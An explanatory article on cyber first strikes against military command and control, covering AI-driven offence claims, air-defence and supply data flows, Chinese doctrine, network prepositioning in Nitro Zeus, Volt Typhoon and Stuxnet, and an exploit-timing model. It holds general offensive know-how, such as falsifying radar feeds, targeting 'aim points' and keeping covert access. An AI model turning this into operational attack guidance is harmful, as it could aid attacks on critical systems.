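# Cyber first strikes on military command and control

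## What a cyber first strike on command and control is meant to do

A cyber first strike on command and control is an attack through computer networks, at or just before the start of a war, on the systems an enemy uses to direct its forces. Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and communications through which commanders learn what is happening and tell their units what to do. The attacker hopes to make undamaged aircraft, missiles and brigades useless by preventing anyone from telling them where the enemy is or giving them orders. Military writers have discussed the idea since the early 1990s. It has drawn renewed attention because AI systems have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and some analysts think a state with a large enough lead in AI could use these systems to attack on a scale that human hackers have never managed.

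The boldest recent version comes from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, testified to a Senate subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans. One result might be a tool so good at finding and exploiting holes in enemy defences that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". The term comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike was one that destroyed so much of the other side's arsenal that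 it could retaliate with little or nothing.

Mitre claims that the victim loses the ability to hack back, but his claim does not extend to its missiles, bombers and submarines. The hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), confirms that he included this limit when he spoke. But the limit is easy to lose. In the video transcript on RAND's website, his sentence ends at "splendid first cyber strike", without the limit. Six months later, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) described what believers in AI-driven military dominance expect, including cyberwarfare "potentially capable of completely disabling retaliatory capabilities", a phrase that covers retaliation of every kind. The paper cites the RAND paper behind Mitre's testimony and the essays of the former OpenAI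 researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

The difference matters because governments may act on the belief whether or not it is true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, warn that the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage could itself drive a dangerous race. Mitre similarly told the senators that rivals' beliefs about what AGI can do could come to matter as much as what it can actually do.

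### One missile engagement and one supply request

A modern force's radar, command post and missile launcher may be some distance apart, and they work as a weapon only when data moves between them. An integrated air defence system takes this arrangement furthest, linking radars, command posts and missile batteries so that one can cue another. *Systems of Systems* (Mattes, 2019), written by a US Air Force major for military planners, divides the work of an integrated air defence system into air surveillance, battle management and weapons control. An attacker can interfere with the data at each stage.

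Suppose an aircraft crosses the border. A radar picks up a return, which might be a bomber or clutter. The system turns the return into a track, a moving point it can follow, and labels it friend, foe or unknown. It must also work out whether three tracks close together are three aircraft or one, since this determines how many missiles to commit. Operators once did most of this by hand, but newer systems fuse the data automatically while a person supervises.

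Falsifying a radar feed is far more useful to an attacker than cutting it. Operators will probably notice quickly if the feed is cut and turn to another sensor. If the feed instead hides a real bomber or shows ten that don't exist, they may remain confident in a false picture. Falsifying the feed is also harder, because the false picture has to match the data from the other sensors.

Next comes the decision to fire. The American Patriot system shows how it works in practice, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) describes the parts. Patriot's radar reaches out more than 100 kilometres and can track more than 100 potential targets. Typically three soldiers run it remotely from an engagement control station, the only crewed element of the unit. In the mode the Army uses, the computer classifies each track, queries it for a friend-or-foe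 response and recommends what to do, and a human makes the final decision. (Patriot can also run the whole process by itself. The Army stopped using that mode after friendly-fire incidents.)

According to an officer interviewed in *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, operators may have as little as 30 seconds to decide, and they rely heavily on higher headquarters to tell them what is a threat. A half-minute delay in the data could therefore use up all of that time. A false identification could make the crew hold fire on an enemy or shoot down a friendly aircraft. If the link to headquarters were cut, a Patriot unit could still operate independently with its own radar, but its crew would know less about who else is in the sky.

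Finally the station orders a launch, and without that order a loaded launcher does not fire. The launcher can be placed away from the radar and can be ready to fire in under nine seconds. In flight, the missile sends the radar data that helps guide it. Someone must then judge whether the missile hit. A false report of a miss wastes a second missile, and a false report of a hit lets the bomber through.

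Mattes wrote his paper largely to persuade American planners that, although an air defence offers many points to attack, breaking any one of them does not necessarily break the defence. The links run over landlines, fibre-optic cable and many kinds of radio, and several engagements proceed in parallel. A Russian S-400 battery has its own surveillance, battle management and weapons control, so it can run a small local version of the whole system. Mattes compares a modern air defence to a social media thread, which carries on when one user leaves. He thinks it improbable that any single attack will permanently break a critical link, and recommends causing many partial effects at once, which together might open a large enough gap for aircraft to destroy an important target.

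The US Army is building more of these connections. Whetston explains in *Integrating Sensory Precision with Fire Control* that the Army's Integrated Battle Command System puts sensors and weapons on one shared fire-control network. A battery that loses its own radar should therefore be able to use another's. The design probably also means that more of the force runs the same software, so a flaw in that software would be present in every unit that uses it. Which effect is larger depends on the engineering, and outsiders can't see much of that.

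Supply moves more slowly and gets less attention. When an artillery battalion runs short of shells, a supply officer enters a request. A logistics headquarters checks it against other units' requests and sets a priority, and a stock system shows which depot holds the right ammunition. The depot issues the shells, a transport unit assigns trucks and a route, and the battalion confirms receipt, which updates the stock figures for the next request. An attacker could block the request, delay it by a day, or change the quantity, the type of shell or the destination. A small error in the stock records might do more harm than an outage, because staff would notice an outage and use the telephone instead, but wouldn't notice a plausible wrong figure until the wrong shells arrived.

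*Cyberwar Strategy and Tactics* (2024) describes a related scenario in which an attacker called Red wants only to delay the deployment of Blue's troops. Red first studies how Blue uses its deployment system. It then writes tools tailored to that system, some to corrupt the data and others to deny Blue the use of it. A delay may be enough in the opening days of a war if Red's own troops are already moving.

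### Where the idea came from

The modern form of the idea comes mostly from the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In March 1993 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote the experience into policy under the name "command and control warfare". The same year, two RAND researchers, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993), offered a more ambitious theory in *Cyberwar Is Coming!*. They argued that the information revolution would produce wars in which the advantage went to the side that could reduce its own uncertainty while increasing the enemy's, and neither mass nor mobility decided the outcome.

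Arquilla and Ronfeldt used "cyberwar" to mean disrupting or destroying an enemy's information and communication systems, by hacking or by other means. They cited as precedents the Mongols and the Blitzkrieg, neither of which involved a computer network.

Chinese strategists studied the same wars and built a doctrine on them. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018) draws on a large body of writing by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. These officers believed that in 1991 the coalition had made Iraq's forces useless before the fighting was over, so it could win without annihilating them. Kosovo in 1999 was a clearer example, because Yugoslavia lost even though its army survived relatively intact. The officers were impressed by the stealth and precision-guided weapons used in both campaigns, not by computer intrusion.

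The PLA drew from this a theory of victory it calls system destruction warfare, which holds that an enemy whose "operational system" stops functioning loses the will and the ability to resist. PLA authors want to break the flow of information by striking data links and network sites until parts of the enemy force are isolated. They want to disable essential capabilities such as C2, reconnaissance and firepower. They also write about hitting the physical nodes behind those capabilities, which Engstrom notes could take a great many precise strikes across a broad battlefield. Finally, they want to disrupt the enemy's timing. If a weapon fails just before its orders arrive, the enemy has to notice, find another weapon and restart the cycle of reconnaissance, decision, attack and assessment.

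All of this assumes that the planner knows which parts of the enemy's system the rest depend on. PLA authors accept this, and tell planners to work out how much each target influences the whole system before choosing. That is a lot to ask of peacetime intelligence. Engstrom also warns that much of what he describes was aspirational when he wrote. PLA authors said the PLA had not yet finished mechanising its forces, let alone networking them.

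### Cyber attack, electronic warfare and kinetic attack

Chinese doctrine allows for both "kinetic" and "nonkinetic" strikes, and some PLA writing puts cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum into a single information domain. Combining them may be sensible for a commander, who cares more about disabling a radar than about the method used, but it makes it harder to judge what cyber attack alone can do.

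A cyber attack in the strict sense breaks into computers. It usually begins with a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware, and an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw. A flaw unknown to the people who could fix it is called a zero-day. The exploit gives the attacker access to the target network, and the payload then produces the effect, such as erasing data or stopping a radar feed. For a strike timed to the first hour of a war, much of this has to happen in peacetime. Planners use the term prepositioning for gaining access early for later use.

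Electronic warfare jams or deceives radars and radios through the electromagnetic spectrum, without breaking into the computers behind them. A jammer has to be within range and keep transmitting, and the radar generally recovers when the jamming stops. Kinetic attack uses physical force, such as a missile, a bomb or gunfire, and its damage lasts until somebody repairs or replaces what it hit.

Malicious code, jamming and a severed cable can look the same to an operator, since any of them may blank the display. Each leaves different traces, but both the attacker and the victim have reasons to keep them secret. Press reports written weeks later tend to credit whichever cause makes the best story.

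The preparation a cyber attack requires also helps explain why strategists connect it with the opening of a war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists, among the characteristics of cyber conflict, that its weapons are likely to be first-strike weapons and that surprise matters more. Unlike a bomb, a cyber weapon may stop working once the enemy is on alert, because the enemy can disconnect machines and change passwords, which may shut out an intruder who has waited for years.

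### Three levels of claim

Writers on cyber first strikes make claims of very different sizes, often in the same paragraph.

The most modest claim is that a cyber attack can have a supporting effect by helping one strike succeed. For example, a radar feed might fail for twenty minutes while a group of aircraft gets through. The effect need not last long or spread far. Establishing the claim requires a case in which the strike worked, the defender's data failed at the right time and place, and an intrusion caused the failure rather than a jammer or a bomb. It is hard to show that an intrusion was the cause and to estimate whether the aircraft would have got through anyway.

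A cyber strike paralyses a force if it stops the force from acting coherently for days. Showing this would require evidence from many units over the same period, such as batteries that did not fire at targets within range, brigades that received no orders, and guns that had no shells while the depots were full. A single disabled radar, or a national headquarters offline for an afternoon, would not be enough. The evidence would also have to cover the defender's response, because an army that switches to radios, couriers and paper and keeps fighting is not paralysed, even if its networks look badly damaged.

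On the public record, cyber attacks have mostly fallen short of this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that people have long called cyber weapons strategic but have almost always used them tactically. He argues that this is because attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, struggled with the secrecy rules around them, and could not assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI to significantly widen the strategic potential of cyber operations, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. If he is right, attackers will be able to work on more targets at once than the past record suggests, but they may still struggle to predict the effects.

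A disarming effect prevents any retaliation, and it requires a different kind of proof than paralysis does. Partial paralysis can still win a campaign, but disarming has to reach every means of hitting back, including submarines at sea and units with standing orders for when headquarters falls silent. The attacker also has to be sure beforehand that the strike will work against one particular enemy, without being able to rehearse it in full. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that takes AI superweapons very seriously, distinguishes the two effects. It argues that an AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure could bring sweeping advantages without cancelling that country's nuclear deterrent.

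Mitre's sentence is about disarming an opponent of one kind of weapon, its ability to retaliate by cyberattack, and even that would be difficult. If the opponent already has access to the attacker's networks, destroying its headquarters does not remove that access. Its operators need little more than computers and a connection, and could work from a third country. To disable the retaliatory cyberstrike completely, the attacker would have to find both the access points in its own networks and the people abroad who can use them.

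## How access to military networks is gained and kept

An attacker who wants to make a radar feed fail in the first hour of a war normally has to be inside the network already. Gaining that access can take months or years, according to *How US cyber operators could take on Iran in cyberspace*, a Breaking Defense article based on interviews with former American military hackers and lawyers.

Public knowledge of this preparation comes largely from two cases. Nitro Zeus was an American plan from around 2010 for a cyberattack on Iran, and people who worked on it later described it to journalists. Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state hacking group that has been breaking into American infrastructure since at least 2021. Almost everything known about the group comes from its victims and the people hunting it.

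### Choosing targets and mapping the network

Planners first decide what they want to stop, then identify the computers it depends on. Mazetti and Sanger (2016) reported in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, first published in the New York Times, that the Nitro Zeus planners wanted to disable Iran's air defences, its communications and crucial parts of its power grid. War planners told the reporters that they had only a sketchy knowledge of how networks connect in Iran or any other hard target. A mistake at this stage can waste all the later work, because the payload may run perfectly on a computer that the targeted system does not depend on.

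The target may also change while the planners are working. American intelligence agencies had a separate plan to put a computer worm into Fordo, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain. Work on the plan seems to have started around September 2009 and sped up in 2012 and 2013. Then Iran slowed its enrichment during nuclear negotiations and later dismantled part of the plant, which removed the reason for the attack.

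Mapping means learning how the network fits together and how its users normally behave. Volt Typhoon does a lot of this before it breaks in, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, issued in February 2024 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and others. The hackers study the network's layout and security measures and identify the key IT staff. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd. They keep mapping once inside, and by 2025 they were stealing sensor readings and operating data from utilities, the security company Dragos told The Record (*Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*).

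### The first foothold

Most intruders start with internet-facing equipment, such as routers, firewalls and remote-login gateways. Volt Typhoon usually gets in this way. It often uses published exploits for known flaws that the owner hasn't patched, but it can also find zero-days. *Silent Train* (2026), by Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the telecom company Lumen, links the group to four confirmed zero-days and a probable fifth. They were in systems that companies use to manage whole networks from one place, so a single flaw could give access to many machines.

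Another way in is through suppliers, because even well-defended organisations give passwords to their contractors. Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that Volt Typhoon has also targeted firms that run other organisations' IT, presumably to reach their customers.

An attacker who can't reach a system over the internet may need an insider or someone who can get close to the equipment. Mazzetti and Sanger could not establish whether the Fordo plan relied on remote entry, physical entry, or human sources inside Iran. Recruiting such a person is ordinary espionage and carries the usual risk that the agent gets caught.

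Breaking in can be fast. Volt Typhoon hides its origin by routing each operation through a chain of hijacked home routers and other devices. It can build a new chain in under two minutes, and its sessions last about four hours on average, according to Black Lotus Labs' lead researcher in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). Dragos describes a separate team, Sylvanite, that gains the first foothold and then hands it to Volt Typhoon. Most of the months or years an operation takes are probably spent finding the flaw beforehand and moving through the network afterwards.

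A failed break-in can be very visible. In November 2012, Syria lost almost all internet access, and people blamed its government. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, later said NSA hackers had accidentally caused the outage while trying to get into the country's core routers, according to BuzzFeed News' *U.S. Hacked Into Iran's Critical Civilian Infrastructure For Massive Cyberattack*.

### Reaching the system that matters

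Intruders rarely gain access first to the machine they want. Volt Typhoon typically steals an administrator's password, logs in as the administrator to move through the office network, and copies the database of user accounts. It then looks for a path to operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. In one confirmed case, the hackers had reached one control system and could have reached a second. A well-maintained barrier between the office network and the OT can stop them at this point, as can changing passwords.

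Military networks often have no connection to the internet, which is a stronger barrier. An intruder can't probe an isolated network from abroad or log in with a stolen password, and can't easily find out what their code did after it arrived. But data still has to get in. Technicians bring updates on laptops and memory sticks, suppliers deliver parts with software already installed, and an air defence command post takes in data from distant radars. Any of these routes could carry hostile code.

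The best-known example of gaining access to an isolated network is Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used to destroy about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant had no internet connection, but the attackers repeatedly got code into it, improving the code each time. In 2019, an American attack reportedly took computers that controlled Iranian missile launchers offline. *Control, Alt, Influence*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes an assessment that such systems "are probably accessible only physically or through third parties in their supply chains".

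A network's isolation is a bigger obstacle to a first strike than it was to the attack on Natanz, where the damage didn't have to happen at a particular minute. A payload that must work as the aircraft cross the border needs a signal from outside or a trigger set in advance, and a preset time is useless if the war starts a day late.

Military systems can also be badly patched. A radar may stay in service for decades, and its crew can't switch it off whenever a fix comes out. Engineers have to check that each change works with the rest of the weapon, and the firm that wrote the software may no longer exist. Isolated systems take even longer to update because somebody has to carry the update to every site. A flaw that an office would fix within a week may remain unpatched for years.

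An attacker must first find a flaw, which is harder in military systems than in commercial equipment. Anyone can buy an office firewall and take it apart, but an air defence computer is not sold to the public, its manuals are secret, and its software may exist nowhere else. RUSI notes that Iran has been moving from imported Russian S-300 missile systems towards its own designs, notably the Bavar-373, since as early as 2012. A foreign agency might be able to study an S-300 bought by another country, but it has fewer ways to obtain a Bavar-373. However, domestic systems are not necessarily safer, because less experienced designers may leave more flaws in them.

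### Aim points

An attacker who can't study or reach a weapon's own computers can look for a more ordinary device connected to them. American officials call this an "aim point", which The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* defines as a mapped node on a network, such as a router, server or other peripheral device. According to these officials, US Cyber Command hit an aim point on a connected military system during the June 2025 raid on Iran's nuclear sites, so it did not have to break into a system at the fortified sites. They would not say what kind of device it was. One said that operators "need to find the Achilles heel", and that such work can be extraordinarily hard against Iran, China, Russia or North Korea.

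Suppose an attacker cannot reach a missile battery's computers, but the battery receives its picture of the sky through a commercial router at a command post. An attacker who controls the router can cut or delay that picture. The attacker can also buy the same model of router, search it for flaws and practise on it, which largely avoids the difficulty of studying a secret weapon.

The attacker still has to know that the battery depends on that router, since the battery may have its own radar or a second line to headquarters. A router is also better suited to cutting a feed than to falsifying it, which is harder. One target might therefore be enough to help a single strike, but paralysing a whole force would take a great many, and the attacker would need to map each one correctly.

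### Testing the payload

An attacker may get only one chance to use code meant to break something, whereas a spy whose code fails can often try again. The attacker therefore wants to rehearse on a copy of the target. The Algemeiner (2016) recounts that Stuxnet's makers tested it in the United States and Israel, on centrifuges identical to Iran's, before deploying it in Iran. President George W. Bush approved its use after CIA officials showed him pieces of a centrifuge it had destroyed.

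A test like this requires the right equipment, running the right version of the software, and people who understand how the victim uses it. No public account gives a reliable figure for how long that takes. Even tests on a good copy can miss problems. Mazzetti and Sanger thought that an attack on Fordo would almost certainly have produced surprises, despite the usual tests in mock facilities. Political pressure can also cut testing short. There is evidence that Israel rushed out a version of Stuxnet without testing it properly. BuzzFeed News reports that this version spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 115 countries, and that researchers found and analyzed it.

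Attackers cannot build a copy of a country's air defence network or power grid to test their code on. They can test it on one radar computer and still have little idea what the rest of the network will do when that computer stops. A confidential source for *Zero Days*, a 2016 documentary about Stuxnet and Nitro Zeus, said that some Nitro Zeus planners did not understand the consequences of what they were proposing. The source said that an attack on part of a grid could accidentally cut off electricity to the entire country.

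### Keeping access until it is needed

The attacker then has to wait, perhaps for years, while the network changes. Staff replace machines and change passwords, and patches close the flaws the attacker used to get in. According to the film's sources, the Nitro Zeus operators went back almost every night to check that each access point still worked. They also made sure that the attack code wouldn't interfere with other software, because a conflict could have exposed the code or set it off by accident.

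Volt Typhoon rarely installs malware, so it leaves less behind. It relies mostly on real passwords and on tools already on the victim's machines, a practice known as living off the land. Once inside, it does very little except return for fresh passwords. In one case it probably copied account databases from three of a victim's servers over four years. CISA found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Other Chinese hackers have apparently kept access for longer. In August 2026 American authorities seized a set of tools that had let intruders into highly sensitive networks undetected for more than eight years, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*.

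Intruders can lose access suddenly. Volt Typhoon was in the network of a small Massachusetts utility, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, for about 300 days. The utility then rearranged its network to remove any access the intruders might still have had, according to ITPro's *300 days under the radar*. In a war, the enemy may also cut connections for its own reasons, which a former military lawyer told Breaking Defense would be a worry in any long campaign against Iran. An attack usually ends the access too, because the victim then knows where to look.

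### Nitro Zeus

Nitro Zeus began under Bush and grew quickly in 2009 and 2010. Barack Obama's aides thought the president had no credible military plan for Iran and feared that an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites would draw the United States into a war. The plan would give Obama an option short of full-scale war, although one participant described it as the largest combination of cyber and kinetic attack the country had ever put together. An NSA unit called Tailored Access Operations was responsible for getting into the networks. Cyber Command would have carried out the attack, and only the president could order it.

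Accounts of the programme's size differ. Officials told Mazzetti and Sanger that it involved thousands of personnel and tens of millions of dollars. The film's sources described hundreds of personnel, hundreds of millions of dollars, and implants (hidden code placed in advance) in hundreds of thousands of Iranian targets. Because the programme was so secret, each source may have seen only part of it.

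More importantly, the accounts differ on how ready the plan was. According to the film, operators already had access to every system they needed. Mazzetti and Sanger are more cautious, reporting that the Americans had placed implants in Iranian networks but writing only that the full plan "would have required" getting into a vast number of networks and staying there. The US government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal. Nitro Zeus is therefore good evidence that a major power prepared seriously for a paralysing attack, but it can't show whether the attack would have worked.

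### Volt Typhoon

CISA and its partners say with high confidence that Volt Typhoon is prepositioning itself so that it can disrupt American infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. The sectors it has entered include communications, energy, transport and water, and some victims are on Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases. In 2023, Microsoft had concluded only that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia, and it held that view with medium confidence (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

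The choice of victims fits a war over Taiwan. Black Lotus Labs found that they were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major bases and logistics networks. They include defence contractors, satellite companies and organisations involved in sensitive military communications, but most are civilian organisations that the armed forces depend on. If China used this access, the most likely military effect would be to slow the movement of American troops and supplies. That could matter a great deal in the first weeks of a war, but it would fall well short of cutting American commanders off from their forces.

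China denies involvement in the intrusions. Its officials have often blamed them on a criminal outfit, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. In August 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to American accusations about a different group by saying that the NSA had prepositioned itself to disrupt China's National Time Service Center, as Feng (2026) reported in *China rejects US cyber smear*.

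Chinese officials were less firm in private. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, they made remarks that the American delegation took as an admission that the intrusions were linked to US support for Taiwan. The Americans concluded that the intrusions were meant to scare the United States away from a war over the island. But the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*.

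The United States has not removed the Volt Typhoon hackers from its networks, although officials' remarks in July 2025 suggested that it had. Kristina Walter, a senior NSA official, said that the hackers had wanted to stay hidden in American networks for a very long time and that "they really failed". An FBI official added that publicity had forced them to abandon their old methods. Both remarks appear in The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure*.

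They may well have been right about the old methods, but Black Lotus Labs had first seen the new chains of hijacked devices in November 2023, shortly before American agencies disrupted the network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon had been using. After that, the group relied more heavily on the chains. It uses each one to enter a single target once and then discards it, so investigators have no lasting network to take down. By October 2026 Black Lotus Labs had notified hundreds of victims and warned that the count was incomplete.

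Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, said in early 2026 that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". He thinks several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but many water utilities never will. Dragos sells security for industrial systems, so it has an interest in people worrying about them. Even so, Lee's account fits the October findings better than Walter's does.

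### Why spying and preparing to attack look alike

The Nitro Zeus implants could be used to monitor Iran or, if the president gave the order, to attack it. An Iranian technician who found one would have had trouble telling which it was for.

Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later advised the Biden White House on AI, examined this problem in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. He built on the security dilemma, an older idea in international relations, in which a state that arms only to protect itself frightens its neighbours into arming too. Buchanan argued that hacking makes the dilemma worse. A state that might one day want to attack has to break in early, but a state that only wants to defend itself also has good reason to break into foreign networks, to learn what the hackers there are planning. A defender who discovers an intruder sees much the same thing in both cases, and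 knows that an intruder who is only spying today could attack later. The safe course is to assume the worst, and the defender's response may well include breaking into the other side's networks.

American agencies think they can sometimes tell spying from preparation for an attack by the choice of target. A water utility holds few secrets worth stealing, and CISA called Volt Typhoon's behaviour inconsistent with traditional espionage. American officials regarded Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against telephone companies, as the sort of spying the United States does itself, but saw Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation.

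That test has become less reliable even for Volt Typhoon. CISA's 2024 advisory described hackers who took passwords and then kept quiet. Mike Horka, the lead researcher on the 2026 findings, told Zetter that his team had since seen them stealing documents about military operations. He thought they were both spying and prepositioning. The choice of target is even less help when the target is a command network or an air defence system, because any serious enemy would want to watch it and also be able to turn it off.

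Implants may also stay in place after a political settlement. After the reports about Nitro Zeus came out, the Stanford researcher Herb Lin asked in *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack* (2016) what had happened to the implants now that Iran had signed the nuclear deal. He guessed that the United States had most likely left them where they were. He wrote that this made good tactical sense, but he did not know whether it was wise.

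## Perishable exploits and the choice of when to use them

A state that can break into an enemy's command network has to decide whether to do it now or wait for a more serious occasion. Breaking in may alert the enemy, who will then fix the flaw that allowed it. But if the state waits, the enemy may fix the flaw anyway or replace the machine. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. The same logic underlies an argument people began making in 2026, that AI will push intelligence agencies to use up their secret exploits early.

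### The model

The model has one attacker with one "cyber resource", the means to exploit a particular weakness in a particular target. That could be a single zero-day, or several combined with help from an insider. Each year the attacker sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the resource. The attacker doesn't know what next year's stakes will be, only how likely each level is.

Persistence (P) is the chance that the resource will still work in a year if the attacker doesn't use it now. Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work in a year if the attacker does. (Security engineers also use "persistence" to mean keeping access to a network.) Both depend partly on the victim, since a careless victim patches late and notices little. A discount factor, w, sets the present value of future gains. If w is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today.

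The attacker picks a threshold T and uses the resource whenever the stakes, s, are at least that high. G(T) is the average gain on those occasions. The value of the resource, V, is then:

V = Pr(s≥T) · [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s≥T)] · wPV

The first term covers years when the stakes are high enough. The attacker collects the gain and has a chance S of keeping the resource. The second term covers the other years, when the attacker waits and keeps it with probability P. V appears on both sides because a resource that survives the year is worth as much then as it is now. Solving for V gives:

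V = Pr(s≥T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T) · w(P − S)]

The numerator is the attacker's expected gain per year. The denominator measures how fast the exploit loses value. The term 1 − wP is the loss that occurs even if the attacker does nothing, and the rest is the extra loss from use.

Using the resource raises the chance of losing it by P − S, and a resource that survives until next year is worth wV today. Each use therefore carries an expected loss of w(P − S)V, and the attacker should act only if today's stakes are higher than that. The attacker has more reason to wait when Persistence is high, because an unused resource will probably still be available later, and more reason to act when Stealth is high, because the resource will probably survive being used. If S equals P, use doesn't add to the risk of losing the resource, so the attacker should use it every year.

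### A worked example

Axelrod and Iliev first model the stakes as the roll of an ordinary die, with values from 1 to 6 equally likely. They set w at 0.9 and assume that using an exploit halves its chance of survival, so S = P/2. An attacker whose exploit has a Persistence of 0.9 should use it on any roll of 3 or more, while one whose exploit has a Persistence of 0.1 should use it on any roll.

The worst international crises matter far more than typical ones. Axelrod and Iliev suggest representing this with a die whose faces are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They say that the best threshold is then higher, but they don't calculate it.

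If Persistence is 0.9, Stealth is 0.45, so 1 − wP is 0.19 and w(P − S) is 0.405. If the attacker waits for stakes of at least 16, two of the six faces qualify and the average gain is 24. The value is then (1/3 × 24) / (0.19 + 1/3 × 0.405) = 8 / 0.325, or about 24.6, and no other threshold gives a higher value.

If Persistence falls to 0.3 and Stealth to 0.15, the two numbers in the denominator become 0.73 and 0.135. Waiting for 16 is then worth 8 / 0.775, or about 10.3. The best threshold is now 2. Five faces qualify, with an average gain of 12.4, so the value is 10.33 / 0.8425, or about 12.3.

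| Threshold | Chance of use in a year | Average gain when used | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/6 | 32 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 1/3 | 24 | **24.6** | 10.3 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 18.7 | 23.8 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 15 | 21.7 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 12.4 | 19.6 | **12.3** |
| 1 | 1 | 10.5 | 17.6 | 12.1 |

When Persistence falls, a resource that the attacker would have saved for a grave crisis becomes worth using in a minor one. An attacker who waits for stakes of 16 has an 83 percent chance of using the resource before it stops working if Persistence is 0.9, but only a 42 percent chance if it is 0.3.

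In the last column, the values for thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 are within about 1 percent of each other, so we can't use the model to determine exactly how minor the crisis should be. But waiting for 16 would lose about a sixth of the value.

The best threshold drops in steps as Persistence falls. It is 16 while Persistence is above about 0.83, 8 between about 0.58 and 0.83, and 4 between about 0.35 and 0.58. Stealth can have a similarly large effect. If Persistence stays at 0.9 but Stealth rises from 0.45 to 0.8, the best threshold falls from 16 to 4 and the resource is worth 40.

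An attack that blinds an air defence at the start of a war has hardly any Stealth, because the victim will notice it. With Stealth at zero, the best threshold is still 16 at a Persistence of 0.9, and it is 4 at a Persistence of 0.3. An attacker whose resource is likely to remain usable therefore has good reason to hold it for years. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by the attacks they see when little is at stake.

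### Stuxnet and three other cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Natanz. They think it had low Persistence because it needed four zero-days, and a fix for any one of them could have stopped it from working. They consider its Stealth fairly good, and it went undetected for 17 months. It sped the centrifuges up in short bursts that wore them out, kept the control panel from showing the change, and erased itself when it finished.

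The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran's enrichment was worth much more before Iran could build a bomb than afterwards. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) quotes an account by the journalist David Sanger, in which President Bush had complained that he could only let Iran get the bomb or go to war, and asked for "a third option".

With low Persistence, good Stealth and high stakes, the best choice in the model is to use the resource as soon as possible, and the attackers apparently did. The delay they gained was probably about six months. The attack damaged only about a fifth of the centrifuges, and Iran seems to have repaired them within two months.

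The worm also escaped, which its makers probably hadn't expected. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the attack broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer and alerted the people who run infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere that such attacks were possible. They say both consequences belonged in the estimate of gains and losses.

The fit with Stuxnet is only weak evidence for the model, because nobody measured the worm's Persistence or Stealth. Axelrod and Iliev inferred them from the history they wanted to explain. The model can fit any early attack if the analyst is free to assume low Persistence, high Stealth or high stakes. In 2012, for example, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with malware that spread to 30,000 workstations. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days, so Stealth was low. Axelrod and Iliev explain the haste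 by high stakes, since Iran wanted to show that it would not take Stuxnet passively. They explain China's routine spying by low Persistence or by high Stealth against some targets.

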